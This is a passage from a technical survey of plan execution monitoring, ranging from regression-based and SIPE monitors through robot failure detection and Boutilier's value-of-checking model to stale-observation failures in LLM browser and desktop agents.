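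Fritz and McIlraith prove that this algorithm executes αᵢ in S* if and only if the remaining plan αᵢ, …, αₘ is valid in S* and i is the greatest such index. The monitor therefore never continues an invalid plan or abandons a valid one. The proof relies on a basic property of regression, that the regressed formula holds before the actions exactly when the original formula holds after them.

PLANEX met only half of this standard because its kernels came from a single proof of the goal. Fritz and McIlraith instead regress the goal formula itself, so "Some box is in R1" still applies to any box, and the monitor stops execution no matter which box makes it true.

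The estimate S* need not describe the whole state. But if it omits a fact the plan depends on, the condition does not follow from D, and the monitor may replan even though the plan would have worked. In the theorem, "valid" means provably valid from the theory and the estimate.

Exact conditions can also become too large to compute. Little and Muise (2026), in *Logical Regression for Planning with Axioms*, study models with axioms, which are rules that derive some facts from others. For example, a rule might state that a robot can reach a room if a chain of open doors leads there. An exact condition would have to cover every such chain. Little and Muise instead compute a set of basic facts that guarantees success. The plan may still work in a state that lacks one of these facts, so a failed test no longer proves that the plan is invalid.

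Little and Muise measured how often the simpler conditions avoid replanning by simulating plans from eight planning domains and changing one randomly chosen fact at a random step. In a domain about lifts, the monitor could continue in 67% of runs on the smallest problem and 48% on the largest. In a shifting maze the rate fell from 41% to 0.2%, and in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban it was about 0.2% for both sizes. Across the domains they list, the rates average only about 37% for the smallest problems and 19% for the largest, although their summary says the monitor avoids replanning roughly half the time. The rates also depend heavily on how many facts in a domain are irrelevant to the plan, so they cannot be used to predict how often a monitor would avoid replanning elsewhere.

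### Recording why each step is in the plan

SIPE, a later planner from SRI, stores more than a list of conditions. In *Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE* (Wilkins, 1984), each part of a plan is linked to the later step that depends on it, or marked as serving the final goal. Planning researchers call this record of reasons the plan's rationale.

The rationale includes conditions that require no action. If the planner needs block R2 to be clear and it already is, SIPE adds an entry called a phantom, which makes the monitor watch that condition until the step that depends on it has run. SIPE also records the assumptions on which it chose each method. If such an assumption fails, SIPE discards the part of the plan that depended on it and looks for another method, rather than trying to make the assumption true again.

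When a user reports an unexpected change, SIPE inserts an imaginary action called "Mother Nature" after the latest real action and gives it the reported effects. It then deduces further consequences. If block D is now on R2, for instance, R2 is no longer clear. Finally, it searches the plan for six kinds of problem, each with a default response:

| Problem | Default response |
|---|---|
| The latest action did not achieve its purpose | Add the purpose to the plan as a new goal |
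| A condition that SIPE was maintaining for a later step is now false | Use a different object, or make the condition true again |
| A coming action uses an object or place that is now unknown | Insert a test before the action |
| A condition that SIPE expected to hold at a later step will be false | Make it true |
| An assumption behind the choice of a method has failed | Use a different object, or choose another method |
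| Parallel branches have finished, but their results no longer all hold | Add the missing results as new goals |

Wilkins demonstrates SIPE on a task with toy blocks. The goal is to put block A on block C and any blue block on any red one. SIPE plans to put the blue block B2 on the red block R2. While it carries out the first move, the user reports that block D has landed on R2. SIPE finds that the phantom "R2 is clear" is now false, looks for another clear red block, and puts B2 on R1 instead. It leaves the rest of the plan unchanged. In a second version of the task, R1 is not allowed, so SIPE adds a step that moves D to the table.

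A false regressed condition shows only that the plan no longer works from that step. SIPE's links also identify what failed and which later step needed it, which helps repair the plan, but the planner has to record the links while it makes the plan. *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (2014) describes the same requirement in two other systems, O-Plan2 and SIADEX, whose monitors take the plan's causal structure as input. Fritz and McIlraith's method can annotate a sequence of actions from any planner, given a model that permits regression.

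SIPE also shared a weakness with PLANEX. Wilkins notes that SIPE had no check for loops, so it could propose the same repair each time the same error occurred.

### Simulating the rest of a program

A robot's instructions may also be a program with loops, choices and procedures. Such a program has no fixed list of remaining actions through which to regress the goal. In *Execution Monitoring of High-Level Robot Programs*, De Giacomo, Reiter and Soutchanski (1998) instead simulate the rest of the program whenever something unexpected happens. Their programs are written in Golog, a robot programming language based on the situation calculus.

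The programmer first adds a goal test to the end of the program. After each step, the monitor checks whether an outside event has occurred. If one has, the monitor simulates the remaining program from the new situation. If the program can still finish and pass the goal test, the monitor treats the event as irrelevant. Otherwise, it searches for the shortest sequence of extra actions that would let the program finish, and inserts that sequence before the remaining program.

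In their demonstration, the program has to build a tower of lettered blocks that spells "rome" or "paris". No block has the letter P, so the program starts on "rome". An outside agent then interferes three times:

- It covers some of the blocks, but leaves at least one usable block for each letter of "rome". The simulated program can finish, and the monitor does nothing.
- It covers the remaining blocks with the letter O. The simulation fails, so the monitor adds one action, which moves a block off an O and onto the table.
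- It stacks three blocks on the O that the program was about to use. The monitor adds three actions to remove them.

A literal comparison would also have raised an alarm for the harmless interference. The example is a simulation in which a person typed in the disturbances, so it shows how the method works but doesn't measure how well it performs.

The method handles lucky accidents poorly. If an outside event achieves the goal but prevents the program from continuing, PLANEX would stop, but De Giacomo and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor will still add repair actions and carry on.

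Simulation and regression also differ in when the computation happens. Fritz explains in his survey that regression is done before execution, so only quick tests remain during execution, but all the conditions must be kept in memory. Simulation stores nothing in advance, but it takes time just when the robot may need to react.

### Plans with a flexible order

The monitors of Fikes and of Fritz and McIlraith follow a fixed sequence, even when the order of some steps is arbitrary. Suppose an agent plans to move files A, B and C into an existing folder in alphabetical order. After it moves A, a colleague moves C into the folder. Only B remains, but no condition in the annotated plan holds, because resuming from any of the three steps requires C to be in the old folder. The monitor replans, although moving B, which is already in the plan, would finish the job.

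A partial-order plan avoids this by specifying only the orderings that matter. Muise, McIlraith and Beck (2011), in *Monitoring the Execution of Partial-Order Plans via Regression*, call such a plan viable in a state if at least one permitted ordering ends with a sequence of steps that is valid from that state. The three moves can run in any order, including A, C, B. The last step of that ordering is possible in the state the colleague left behind, so the plan is viable and the agent moves B.

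Muise and colleagues regress the goal through the partial order, removing one possible last action at a time and combining cases that leave the same conditions. For k independent actions this gives 2ᵏ − 1 conditions, while checking every ordering separately would take too long because there are k! orderings. They compile the result into a decision diagram, a branching series of true-or-false tests that ends either in an action or in a call to replan. When several actions could come next, the diagram gives the one that leaves the fewest actions to complete.

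On problems from five domains of the International Planning Competition, the partial-order monitor could continue from 1 to 2.5 times as many states as a monitor for a single sequence. This measure counts every combination of facts, including impossible ones such as a truck being in two cities, so it is only a rough guide to the practical benefit. The decision diagram also found the next action 2 to 17 times faster, though this often saved just a few milliseconds. Muise and colleagues measured that speed-up with diagrams built from ordinary sequential plans, so it does not come from the flexible order.

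Muise and colleagues found much larger gains in domains they designed to have few ordering constraints. The advantage in the number of states grew exponentially as the number of independent actions rose from 2 to 10. In another designed domain, random events kept making facts false. The partial-order monitor always reached the goal, while the sequential monitor's success rate fell towards zero as the plans grew longer. These domains show what the method can do under favourable conditions. The number of conditions also grows quickly, and they found it unwieldy beyond about 15 independent actions.

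### Checking that a plan is still the best one

A plan that is still valid may no longer be a good one. Fritz and McIlraith call a plan optimal if it is valid and no other valid plan is preferable, for example because it costs less. Monitoring optimality therefore requires tracking the alternatives as well as the plan.

Suppose an agent has to buy four items. Driving to market 1 and back costs 10 and each item there costs 5, for a total of 30. Market 2 costs 20 to visit and charges 3 per item, for a total of 32, so the agent chooses market 1. If the order then rises to six items, the totals become 40 and 38. The plan to visit market 1 is still valid, but market 2 is now cheaper. A price change at a third market would make no difference if none of the plans under consideration included that market.

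Fritz and McIlraith take the alternatives from the planner's search. Their planner uses A*, which first extends the partial plan with the lowest estimated total cost. This total is the cost so far plus an estimate of the remaining cost that is never too high. When the search ends, the planner has a list of partial plans that it did not pursue because their estimated costs were higher. The monitor stores this list, along with sequences that the planner rejected as impossible, since an outside change might make them possible. It regresses the costs and preconditions of every alternative to the current step.

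The monitor, monoplex, compares the expected and observed situations and recalculates only the formulas that contain a changed fact. It replans if an alternative now looks better than the current plan.

Fritz and McIlraith tested monoplex on nine problems in which an agent buys goods at several markets. They changed one fact at a time, for instance by raising or lowering a number by up to half, which produced 2,574 test cases. On average, monoplex was 209 times faster than planning from scratch, and it was slower in only 8 cases. In a second domain, about scheduling orders, the average speed-up was 140. The results for the market problems break down as follows:

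| Result | Cases |
|---|---|
| The monitor confirmed that the plan was still optimal | 1,785 |
| The plan had become invalid | 105 |
| An alternative looked better, and replanning found a different plan | 344 |
| An alternative looked better, but replanning found that the old plan was still optimal | 340 |

Almost half of the alarms about better alternatives were therefore false. They occur because the monitor compares the plan with unfinished alternatives, which may look better than the plan but later prove worse or lead nowhere. The monitor could find this out only by planning further. It errs on the safe side. Fritz and McIlraith prove that whenever monoplex continues, the plan is optimal according to the model.

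The large speed-up depends on most changes being irrelevant or having limited consequences. In 545 cases the change affected nothing that monoplex had stored, so it had no formulas to recalculate. Fritz and McIlraith also chose all the changes themselves and gave the monitor the new state directly, so the measured times do not include finding out what had changed.

### What each monitor needs

All of these methods require someone to supply an action model and an estimate of the current state. All except literal comparison also need a statement of the plan's purpose. The form of each input varies by method.

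| Monitor | Action model | Goal | State estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal comparison | A model that predicts the next state | None | Observations in the same format as the predictions |
| Fritz and McIlraith, validity | Preconditions and effects in a language that permits regression | A goal formula | An estimate of the situation, which may be incomplete |
| Wilkins (SIPE) | Descriptions of actions and rules for deducing their consequences | Goals linked to the steps that serve them | Correct statements about what has changed |
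| De Giacomo and colleagues | Preconditions and effects precise enough to simulate a program | A test at the end of the program | A record of every outside event |
| Muise and colleagues | STRIPS preconditions, add lists and delete lists | A set of facts | The truth or falsity of each fact that the diagram tests |
| Fritz and McIlraith, optimality | As for validity, with the cost of each action | A goal formula, a measure of preference and the planner's alternatives | As for validity |

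The state estimate is the least realistic of these requirements. Fritz and McIlraith take it as given. Wilkins assumes that users or other programs report changes correctly, and leaves aside what he calls the "pixels to predicates" problem of turning camera images into statements such as "D is on R2". De Giacomo and colleagues concede that a robot rarely sees an outside event happen. They suggest it could infer the event from the facts that have changed. It would still have to observe those facts.

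Regression reduces this burden somewhat, because it identifies the facts that matter. Fritz points out that a monitor does not have to choose between two explanations of what went wrong if the plan would succeed under both. An agent that has created the folder NEW and is about to move file A only needs to check whether the folder exists and whether A is still in its old place. If it gets either answer wrong, the monitor can follow the algorithm correctly and still order a move that destroys the file.

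## Detecting failures that cannot be seen directly

Wilkins assumed that SIPE would receive facts as predicates, or ready-made statements. Real sensors deliver distances, images and wheel rotations, and some conditions have no sensor. For example, a delivery robot may have no way to tell which books are in its tray.

A robot can often detect a failure it cannot see directly by working out what else it should observe if the action succeeded, and checking for that. Engineers in industrial control call a related problem fault detection and isolation, and Ola Pettersson's 2005 survey of robot monitoring uses their terms to classify the robot methods. These methods differ mainly in where the robot's expectations come from.

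### Expectations from knowledge about rooms

Suppose a robot drives to an office. The only effect in the action model is that the robot is now in that office, and the robot's position estimate matches. This match is weak evidence that the robot arrived, because the estimate may be wrong if the wheels slipped on the way.

Bouguerra, Karlsson and Saffiotti (2008), in *Monitoring the execution of robot plans using semantic knowledge*, get a second source of evidence from general knowledge about the places and objects in the plan. For the office, the method works as follows:

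1. The robot takes the expected effect of the action, that it is in room 12, and looks up what kind of room that is.
2. Room 12 is an office, and the knowledge base describes an office as a room with a desk and a chair. The robot concludes that it should be able to find both.
3. It looks for them.
4. If it finds them, it accepts that the action worked. If they are missing, it doubts its location.

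The desk and chair are implicit expectations because the listed effects of driving don't include them. The same description of an office applies to every action that ends in an office. A robot can also use knowledge of what a room usually lacks. *Planning Domain + Execution Semantics* (Konečný, Stock and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the method with a living room, which typically contains a television but not a washing machine. A robot that expects to be in the living room but sees a washing machine has reason to think it took a wrong turn.

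Bouguerra and colleagues built two versions. The simpler one assumes that actions have predictable effects and that sensors are reliable. It uses LOOM, a program that stores definitions of categories and draws conclusions from them. Even with a perfect camera, a robot can miss a desk because it has looked at only half the room, so it should look at the rest before it rejects the location.

The second version uses probabilities, since cameras miss things and some offices have no desk. In an example with invented numbers, the robot assigns a 90% probability to being in the office and 10% to being in the kitchen next door before looking. 95% of offices and 5% of kitchens have a desk. The camera detects a desk 80% of the time when there is one and wrongly reports one 10% of the time when there isn't.

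In an office, the camera can fail to report a desk because it misses one that is there (0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19) or because there is none and it correctly reports nothing (0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045). The total is 0.235. The same sum for a kitchen gives 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.865. If the robot looks and sees no desk, Bayes' rule gives:

P(office | no desk seen) = (0.9 × 0.235) / (0.9 × 0.235 + 0.1 × 0.865) ≈ 0.71

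The office is still the better guess, but it is less certain than before. If the robot looks again from another angle and still sees no desk, the probability falls to about 48%. This assumes the camera's errors on the two looks are independent. If the same cupboard blocks the view both times, the second look adds little information.

The calculation also shows which objects are worth looking for. If chairs are as common in kitchens as in offices, a missing chair leaves the probability unchanged. For the same reason, finding a desk does not help the robot tell one office from another. A robot that enters the wrong office will find everything it expects, unless the knowledge base also contains something specific to the right office.

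Bouguerra and colleagues tested both versions in simulation and on real robots. How well the method works depends on the knowledge base as well as the camera. It can raise a false alarm in an unusual office, and it has no expectations to check in a room that the knowledge base doesn't describe.

### Expectations about timing

Some actions leave evidence only while they are running. Konečný and colleagues consider a robot waiter that picks up a mug from a counter. The camera may not reliably show whether the robot is holding the mug, but the gripper can detect that it cannot close completely, which means something is in it.

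When the signal appears and how long it lasts show what happened. Konečný and colleagues record each fact and action with a start time and an end time, and specify how the intervals should relate. "Holding the mug" should begin while the pick-up is still running and continue after it ends. This lets the monitor distinguish two failures:

| What the gripper detects | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| No object at any time during the pick-up | The mug slipped away immediately and is still on the counter |
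| An object at first, but none by the end of the pick-up | The robot lifted the mug and then dropped it |
| An object that is still there when the pick-up ends | The robot has the mug |

A monitor that checked only the final state would treat the first two cases alike, although the mug may be on the counter in one and on the floor in the other.

The same approach works for driving. A robot driving from a table to the counter should stop being "at the table" before the action ends. If it still appears to be there, the motors may be faulty, something may be blocking the way, or the sensors may not have registered that it left. The timing reveals the discrepancy but not its cause.

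Before execution, the monitor combines these constraints into a network and calculates the earliest and latest time at which each fact may start or end. Each observation narrows the remaining time ranges, and an observation outside its range signals a failure. Konečný and colleagues let the designer choose how strict the constraints are for each action. If an effect may appear at any time after its action, delays cause no false alarms, but the monitor can never conclude that the effect has failed to appear.

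They keep the timing rules outside the planner, in what they call an execution model. The rules depend on the robot's hardware, so a different gripper requires new rules but not a new planning domain. The execution model also records each object's category. In one version of the task, the plan contains a placeholder for any mug on the counter, and the robot chooses a specific mug when it gets there. It can therefore continue if someone has removed the mug it remembered, and the recorded categories keep it from taking the vase instead.

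Konečný and colleagues demonstrated the monitor on a simulated PR2, a two-armed robot on wheels, where picking up the mug was the action that failed most often. They do not give error rates. The simulator supplied perfect object recognition, so the demonstration does not show how the method performs when the robot mistakes one mug for another. The gripper would not reveal that mistake, because it detects only that it is holding something.

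### Conditions watched throughout an action

A failure can also happen long after an action has succeeded. If a helicopter picks up a box of medicine and drops it on the way, checking the next action's preconditions will reveal the loss only when the helicopter tries to put the box down. Doherty, Kvarnström and Heintz (2009), in *A temporal logic-based planning and execution monitoring framework for unmanned aircraft systems*, describe a monitor that can keep checking a condition for as long as it matters. They developed it for an unmanned Yamaha helicopter intended for tasks such as delivering supplies after a disaster.

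The designer writes each condition in a temporal logic, a language for statements about how things change over time. It has three main operators:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| □ φ | φ is true from now on |
| ◇[0, t] φ | φ is true at some point within the next t milliseconds |
| φ U[0, t] ψ | ψ becomes true within t milliseconds, and φ is true until then |

The condition for picking up a box is:

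exec U[0, 5000] (attached(uav, box) U executing-detach-box(uav, box))

Here "exec" means that the pick-up action is running. The formula requires the box to become attached within five seconds, while the action is still running, and to stay attached until the helicopter begins to put it down. The monitor starts checking this formula just before the pick-up.

Without knowing which action is running, the designer would need a substitute. Doherty and colleagues consider an altitude rule: a box that is attached at 7 metres or more must stay attached until the helicopter descends to 4 metres. This rule misses a box that falls before the helicopter reaches 7 metres. It also stops applying if the helicopter descends to 4 metres for some other reason.

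The system can derive the better formula from the plan. The pick-up makes "attached" true, putting the box down requires it, and no action in between changes it. A triangle table records this kind of dependency. The system monitors only the dependencies that the designer marks, because violating some is harmless and sensing others takes a lot of resources.

Other formulas detect hidden causes through their consequences. For example, the helicopter may be unable to weigh its load, but if it fails to gain enough altitude within a set time after take-off, the load may be too heavy. The response can then include correcting the planner's assumption about how much the helicopter can lift.

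**Updating a formula.** The monitor doesn't store a history of past states. After each new observation, it rewrites the formula into what must be true from then on, a procedure called progression. Suppose the helicopter's speed must never stay above a limit for more than a second:

□ ◇[0, 1000] speed ≤ limit

The monitor receives a new state every 100 milliseconds. As long as the speed is within the limit, the formula does not change. When a reading is too high, the monitor adds a requirement that the speed return to the limit within 900 milliseconds. If the next reading is also too high, 800 milliseconds remain. That reading also creates its own 900-millisecond requirement, but the monitor can drop it because the stricter one covers it. One acceptable reading removes the extra requirement. After 11 high readings in a row, the formula becomes false and the monitor reports a violation.

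**False alarms.** The simpler rule "the speed is always within the limit" would raise an alarm at a single faulty reading. Doherty and colleagues warn that a persistent false alarm can be worse than a missed minor failure, because a robot that repeatedly detects failures may stop working altogether. Allowing a second for the speed to return to the limit prevents alarms from isolated errors but delays the detection of real failures. The rule can also be too lenient, since one low reading per second satisfies it even if all the others are too high. A stricter rule requires the speed to return to the limit and stay there for a while.

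Late data can also cause false alarms, because readings from different parts of the system take different times to arrive. The monitor can wait for more readings before it evaluates a state, but it then detects real failures later by the same amount of time.

On the helicopter's 1.4 GHz computer, the monitor could update about 2,500 formulas like the speed rule within each 100-millisecond interval, even in the worst case. The emergency missions needed at most a few dozen at a time. Monitoring a one-hour limit takes no more computation than monitoring a one-second limit. According to Doherty and colleagues, any slowdown would come from getting and processing the sensor data.

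**Testing.** Doherty and colleagues tested only the formulas about flight on the real helicopter, because the winch and electromagnet for lifting boxes were not ready. The helicopter was so stable that the monitor had few failures to detect. The team tested the other formulas in simulation, where they deliberately made the helicopter drop boxes or fail to take off. Unplanned failures also occurred in simulation, such as boxes that bounced or rolled away after they landed. But the simulator gave the system each box's exact final position, and the team had not yet tested how a real helicopter would find a lost box before replanning.

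After a violation, the helicopter cancels its plan, hovers, carries out any special response attached to the formula and calls the planner. The response can include counting failed attempts. When the count reaches a limit, the helicopter tries another method, gives up part of the goal or asks a person for help. PLANEX and SIPE had no such limit.

### Finding the cause

Specific conditions catch only the failures that a designer has anticipated. In *Robust execution monitoring for navigation plans*, Fernandez and Simmons (1998) therefore arrange an indoor robot's monitors in layers, from general to specific. A general monitor might check only whether an action is taking too long. According to Doherty and colleagues, it covers any cause of delay, but it reacts late and gives little information about what went wrong. A specific monitor, such as one that detects spinning on the spot, reacts sooner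 and gives more information, but covers fewer failures.

Unlike prediction, diagnosis works backward from a discrepancy to an event that would explain it. The cause matters because the same symptom can require different responses. Fichtner, Großmann and Thielscher (2003), in *Intelligent Execution Monitoring in Dynamic Environments*, point out that a robot may be stuck because a person is in the way, a door is closed, there is a bump in the floor, or its position estimate is wrong.

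In their office delivery robot, each action has normal and abnormal preconditions. The robot must establish the normal ones before it plans the action. To deliver a book, for example, it must have the book and be in the recipient's office. The abnormal ones concern unusual problems, such as a lost book or a missing recipient. The robot assumes these problems are absent and considers them only if the action fails.

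This is a practical response to the qualification problem. The robot doesn't have to rule out every obstacle before it acts, but it has a list of possible causes when something goes wrong. The designer ranks the causes by likelihood and can put "unexplained failure" last for cases the other entries don't cover.

Fichtner and colleagues demonstrate the method with a robot that has to take book 1 to Steffen and book 2 to Sylvia. The robot has no sensor that can identify what is in its tray. It visits Steffen first, and the delivery appears to succeed, but Sylvia then refuses the book it brings her.

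The robot searches its history and finds two possible explanations. Book 2 may have been lost on the way, or Steffen may have taken the wrong book. Both books were in the tray when the robot visited Steffen, so a mix-up was possible, and the designer has ranked that explanation higher. The robot updates its record to show Steffen with book 2 and book 1 still in the tray. It then plans to return to Steffen, swap the books and go back to Sylvia. Steffen confirms the mistake, and both deliveries succeed. If he had not had book 2, the robot could have tried the other explanation.

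The failure occurred one delivery before its symptom appeared. A monitor that attributed the symptom to the latest action would have had the robot try to give Sylvia the same book again. Fichtner and colleagues note that two comparable robot systems had prewritten responses to failures of the current action but did not consider undetected failures of earlier ones.

This robot also could not see door sills, which could trap PLANEX. After failing to pass through a door, it recorded that something was wrong there and took another route. These records expired after a fixed time, as did its observations of open and closed doors. Otherwise, a robot that had found every route closed might have waited forever. However, the robot might retry a door with a permanent sill each time the record expired.

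Fichtner and colleagues ran the scenarios several times on a real robot and report that it completed its deliveries, but they give no failure counts. They acknowledge that the ranking involves a good deal of speculation and that someone must write it in advance. In the example, the first guess was right, and a wrong one would only have meant an extra trip. They suggest that a robot could instead use more sensing to test the competing explanations before choosing one.

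### Expectations learned from examples

People have to write the rules for all of these monitors. Engineers can instead train a detector on recordings of robots at work. If the recordings show only successful runs, the detector can flag a new run that looks unusual. If they also include failures, it can learn to distinguish failures from successes. Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text, are more general. A program can give such a model pictures from before and after a step, describe the step, and ask whether it worked.

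The model can translate pixels into predicates, a step that Wilkins left open. It can judge whether a mug is upright or a drawer is fully closed without a separate rule for each object and camera angle. It may also detect a problem that no designer thought to describe, such as a cloth caught in the drawer.

Accuracy alone is a poor measure of whether such a detector is useful, because most steps in a working system succeed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 2% of steps fail, and that a detector catches 90% of failures but raises an alarm at 5% of successful steps. In 1,000 steps, it will catch 18 of the 20 failures and raise 49 false alarms, so only about a quarter of its alarms will be real. If its errors are independent, a ten-step plan in which everything goes right has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Raising the threshold for an alarm reduces false alarms but causes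 the detector to miss more failures.

These rates apply only to tasks like those in the test. A detector trained on pictures of mugs on counters may treat an unfamiliar kitchen as a failure, or miss a failure that looks different from its examples. A written rule can also be wrong in a new setting, but a person can read it and see what it assumes. The rule that a box must stay attached until the helicopter puts it down applies to any box, if the robot can sense the attachment.

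Written expectations also make an alarm easier to interpret. A violated formula identifies the condition that failed, and the timing rules for the mug distinguish a missed grasp from a dropped mug, whereas a learned detector may return only a score. A vision-language model can add an explanation, but the explanation may be wrong, so a robot that relies on it for a repair needs some way to check it.

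Images alone can miss a mistake like the one with the two books. A picture of Steffen taking a book from the tray looks like a successful delivery, and a detector could recognise the mistake only if it could tell the books apart and had information about which one was his. The robot found the mistake later because it had a record of its deliveries and a rule about how they could go wrong. A learned detector may do better with the slipping mug, because it might recognise an unstable grip before the gripper loses contact.

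A designer can combine the approaches by using a vision-language model to classify whether the box is attached and passing its answers to a temporal-logic monitor. The monitor could then filter out isolated mistakes by requiring the same answer for a full second. But if the model consistently mistook a box hanging just below the magnet for an attached one, the error would pass the filter.

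## When to check a precondition and what a check is worth

Doherty and colleagues let the designer choose which conditions the helicopter monitors, partly because sensing takes resources. The designer must decide which checks are worth the resources they use and when to make them. *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions* (Boutilier, 2000) shows how to calculate this.

He starts from two extreme policies. The first is to check, at every step, every condition that any later step needs. This finds failures early, but it requires many checks and may lead a driver to abandon a route because of a traffic jam that will clear hours before the driver gets there. The second is to check only the current state and replan when something has already gone wrong. This requires little checking, but a driver who learns of a jam only after getting stuck in it has few good options left.

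### The value of one check

Suppose a driver wants to go from A to C through B, and the road from B to C may be blocked. There is a detour from A and a worse one from B. Boutilier gives the expected value of checking the road at B as:

EVOI(B) = Pr(B) × (v(π_B) − v(π_fail))

Pr(B) is the probability that the road is blocked by the time the driver reaches B. v(π_B) is the value of the detour from B, and v(π_fail) is the value of driving into the blockage and finding a way out. The check is worth making if the result is greater than its cost.

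Suppose the normal route is worth 100, the detour from B is worth 60, and getting stuck is worth 20. If the road has a 10% chance of being blocked, the check is worth 0.1 × (60 − 20) = 4. A driver should check if doing so lowers the trip's value by 1, but not if it lowers it by 5.

Checking at A is harder to value, because it depends on what the driver will do at B. Suppose the road has an 8% chance of being blocked at departure and a 2% chance of becoming blocked on the way, blockages don't clear, and each check costs 1. The expected values are:

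| Policy | Detour from A worth 80 | Detour from A worth 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Never check | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| Check at A only | 95.8 | 94.6 |
| Check at B only | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Check at A, and again at B if the road was clear | 95.7 | 94.5 |

If the detour from A is much better than the one from B, the driver should check before leaving. A clear report lowers the chance of a blockage at B to about 2%, so a second check is worth only about 0.9, less than it costs. If the two detours are almost equally good, the driver loses little by waiting to check until B, where the report will be more up to date. The driver has another reason to wait if blockages can clear by themselves.

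### Faulty reports and several preconditions

Boutilier's full model needs more numbers. For each precondition, someone has to estimate how likely it is to fail at each step, how likely it is to become true again by itself, the penalty for checking it, and how often the check gives a wrong answer. The model also needs the value of the best alternative plan at each step and the value of trying an action whose precondition has failed. At every step, the agent chooses which conditions to check, updates its probabilities, and then continues or abandons the plan.

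Errors can make a check worthless. In one of Boutilier's test problems, a check misses 30% of failures and wrongly reports a failure for 10% of conditions that hold. If a condition has a 1% chance of having failed, a report of failure raises that chance to only about 7%. In the same problem, completing the plan is worth 20, the best alternative at the first step is worth 12, and a failure at that step leaves the agent with 10. Considering that step alone, the agent should abandon the plan only if the chance of failure is above 80%. It would continue whatever the check reported, so it has no reason to run the check.

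The exact calculation soon becomes too large. With n preconditions there are 2ⁿ combinations of true and false, up to 2ⁿ sets of checks to choose from, and up to 2ⁿ combinations of reports. For three preconditions each number is at most 8, but the solution must cover every possible set of probabilities and include a response to every report at every later step. An easy three-step problem took 2.7 hours on a computer of the time. Boutilier stopped the solver after 21 hours on a harder one.

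His approximation solves a separate problem for each precondition, as if no other precondition could fail. Each problem has only two states, one check and two possible reports. During execution, the agent makes every check that any of the solutions recommends, and abandons the plan if any of them recommends abandoning it. The approximation took about six seconds on the easy problem and about four hours for a plan of 400 steps.

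The simple combination can be too optimistic. If five preconditions each have a 90% chance of holding, no single one may be doubtful enough to justify abandoning the plan, but the chance that all five hold is only 59%. A second version therefore works backwards from the last step and lowers the value of reaching each later step to allow for what may still go wrong.

Boutilier compared both versions with the exact solution on the easy problem, using 1,331 combinations of starting probabilities. The simple version lost 4.9% of the achievable value on average and 16.6% at worst, while the adjusted version lost 4.7% and 14.2%. When every precondition had at least a 90% chance of holding, the simple version made only optimal decisions. This result is encouraging because people usually choose plans whose preconditions are likely to hold, but it comes from one small problem. The method also assumes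 that preconditions fail independently, which is not true when, for example, one storm blocks several roads.

### Early warning from causal links

*Pike*, a program for executing robot plans, monitors conditions continuously instead of deciding when a check is worthwhile. Levine (2012) built it around causal links, which resemble the links between steps in SIPE, and describes it in *Monitoring the Execution of Temporal Plans for Robotic Systems*. Pike monitors each condition from the end of the action that makes it true until the start of the action that requires it.

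Levine illustrates the benefit with a robot that has 20 seconds to stack three blocks. The robot puts block 2 on block 3, but half a second later block 2 falls off. A monitor that checks only the next action detects no problem, because picking up block 1 doesn't require block 2 to be in place. It detects the fall at 11 seconds, when the robot is about to put block 1 on top. The robot has to put block 1 down, restack block 2 and pick block 1 up again, and it finishes after 26 seconds. Pike detects the broken link at once, while the gripper is still empty, and the robot finishes after 18.5 seconds.

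Pike accepts plans with flexible timing, whereas a triangle table needs a fixed sequence of actions. With flexible timing, it may be unclear in advance which of two actions will supply a condition last. Pike therefore stores all the candidates and, during execution, monitors the link from the one that finished last. Levine proves that, provided the remaining actions work as described and nothing else interferes, the plan can still succeed if and only if every active link holds.

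In more than 1,500 simulated runs of five-action plans, Levine deleted a random fact from the state and measured how long Pike took to report a broken link. Pike typically took 20 to 60 milliseconds. Preparing a plan of about 150 actions took up to a minute.

The simulator sent Pike the whole state many times a second, but a real agent may have to use time or other resources for each observation. Pike also does not estimate how likely a condition is to fail or recover, so it would replan for the distant traffic jam as soon as the jam appeared. Causal links show which conditions to watch and for how long, and Boutilier's calculation shows whether watching them is worthwhile.

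### The gap between check and action

A condition can also change after the last check. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. For a language agent, the gap between check and action often includes the time the model takes to choose the action. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) measured the time from screenshot to click or keystroke on ten desktop tasks with Claude Opus 4.6. It averaged 6.5 seconds and ranged from 3.2 to 13.2 seconds.

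The gap can also span several tool calls. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) examined 66 tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work. In 56 of them, the correct sequence of calls reads something, such as a calendar, and later relies on it being unchanged, so a change in between could matter. The count doesn't measure how often such changes happen.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten open-source browser agents on nine artificial pages and five real websites. They distinguish three kinds of change:

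| Change | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | A pop-up covers the link the agent is about to click | Seven agents clicked the wrong thing |
| Data | A ticket rises from $500 to $700 after the agent decides to buy it for at most $600 | All ten failed |
| Expiry | A one-time password expires before the agent submits it | All ten failed |

The three agents that resisted layout changes select an element of the page, such as a particular link, instead of a screen position. This doesn't help when the link stays the same but the price beside it changes.

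Speed alone doesn't explain such failures. Chen and Wang (2026), in *One Step, Four Clocks*, had the model Qwen3.8-27B click a moving balloon. It succeeded in every trial when the screen waited for it and in none when the balloon kept moving, although its clicks arrived before the deadline. They distinguish four ways to fail:

- The agent never sees the relevant change.
- It sees the change but acts on an older observation.
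- The action is correct when the agent commits to it, but the screen changes before the action arrives.
- The action arrives after the opportunity has ended.

Agents often don't recheck on their own. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues) finds that by default agents ignore the time that passes between messages, so they may skip a necessary tool call or repeat one needlessly. In *Global Coherence* (2026), researchers changed a figure in telephone-company records after an agent had read it, and in all ten runs the agent went ahead with the old figure. The researchers made these changes deliberately, so the result doesn't show how often such changes happen in practice.

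### Checking again at the moment of use

The simplest remedy is to repeat the check just before acting. Jiang and colleagues added a program that records changes to the page while the model is thinking and cancels the action if it finds any. The program prevented every stale action in their tests, whereas a warning in the prompt had no measurable effect. It added less than 0.05 seconds per step and cut the time between the last check and the action from roughly 10 seconds to 0.13.

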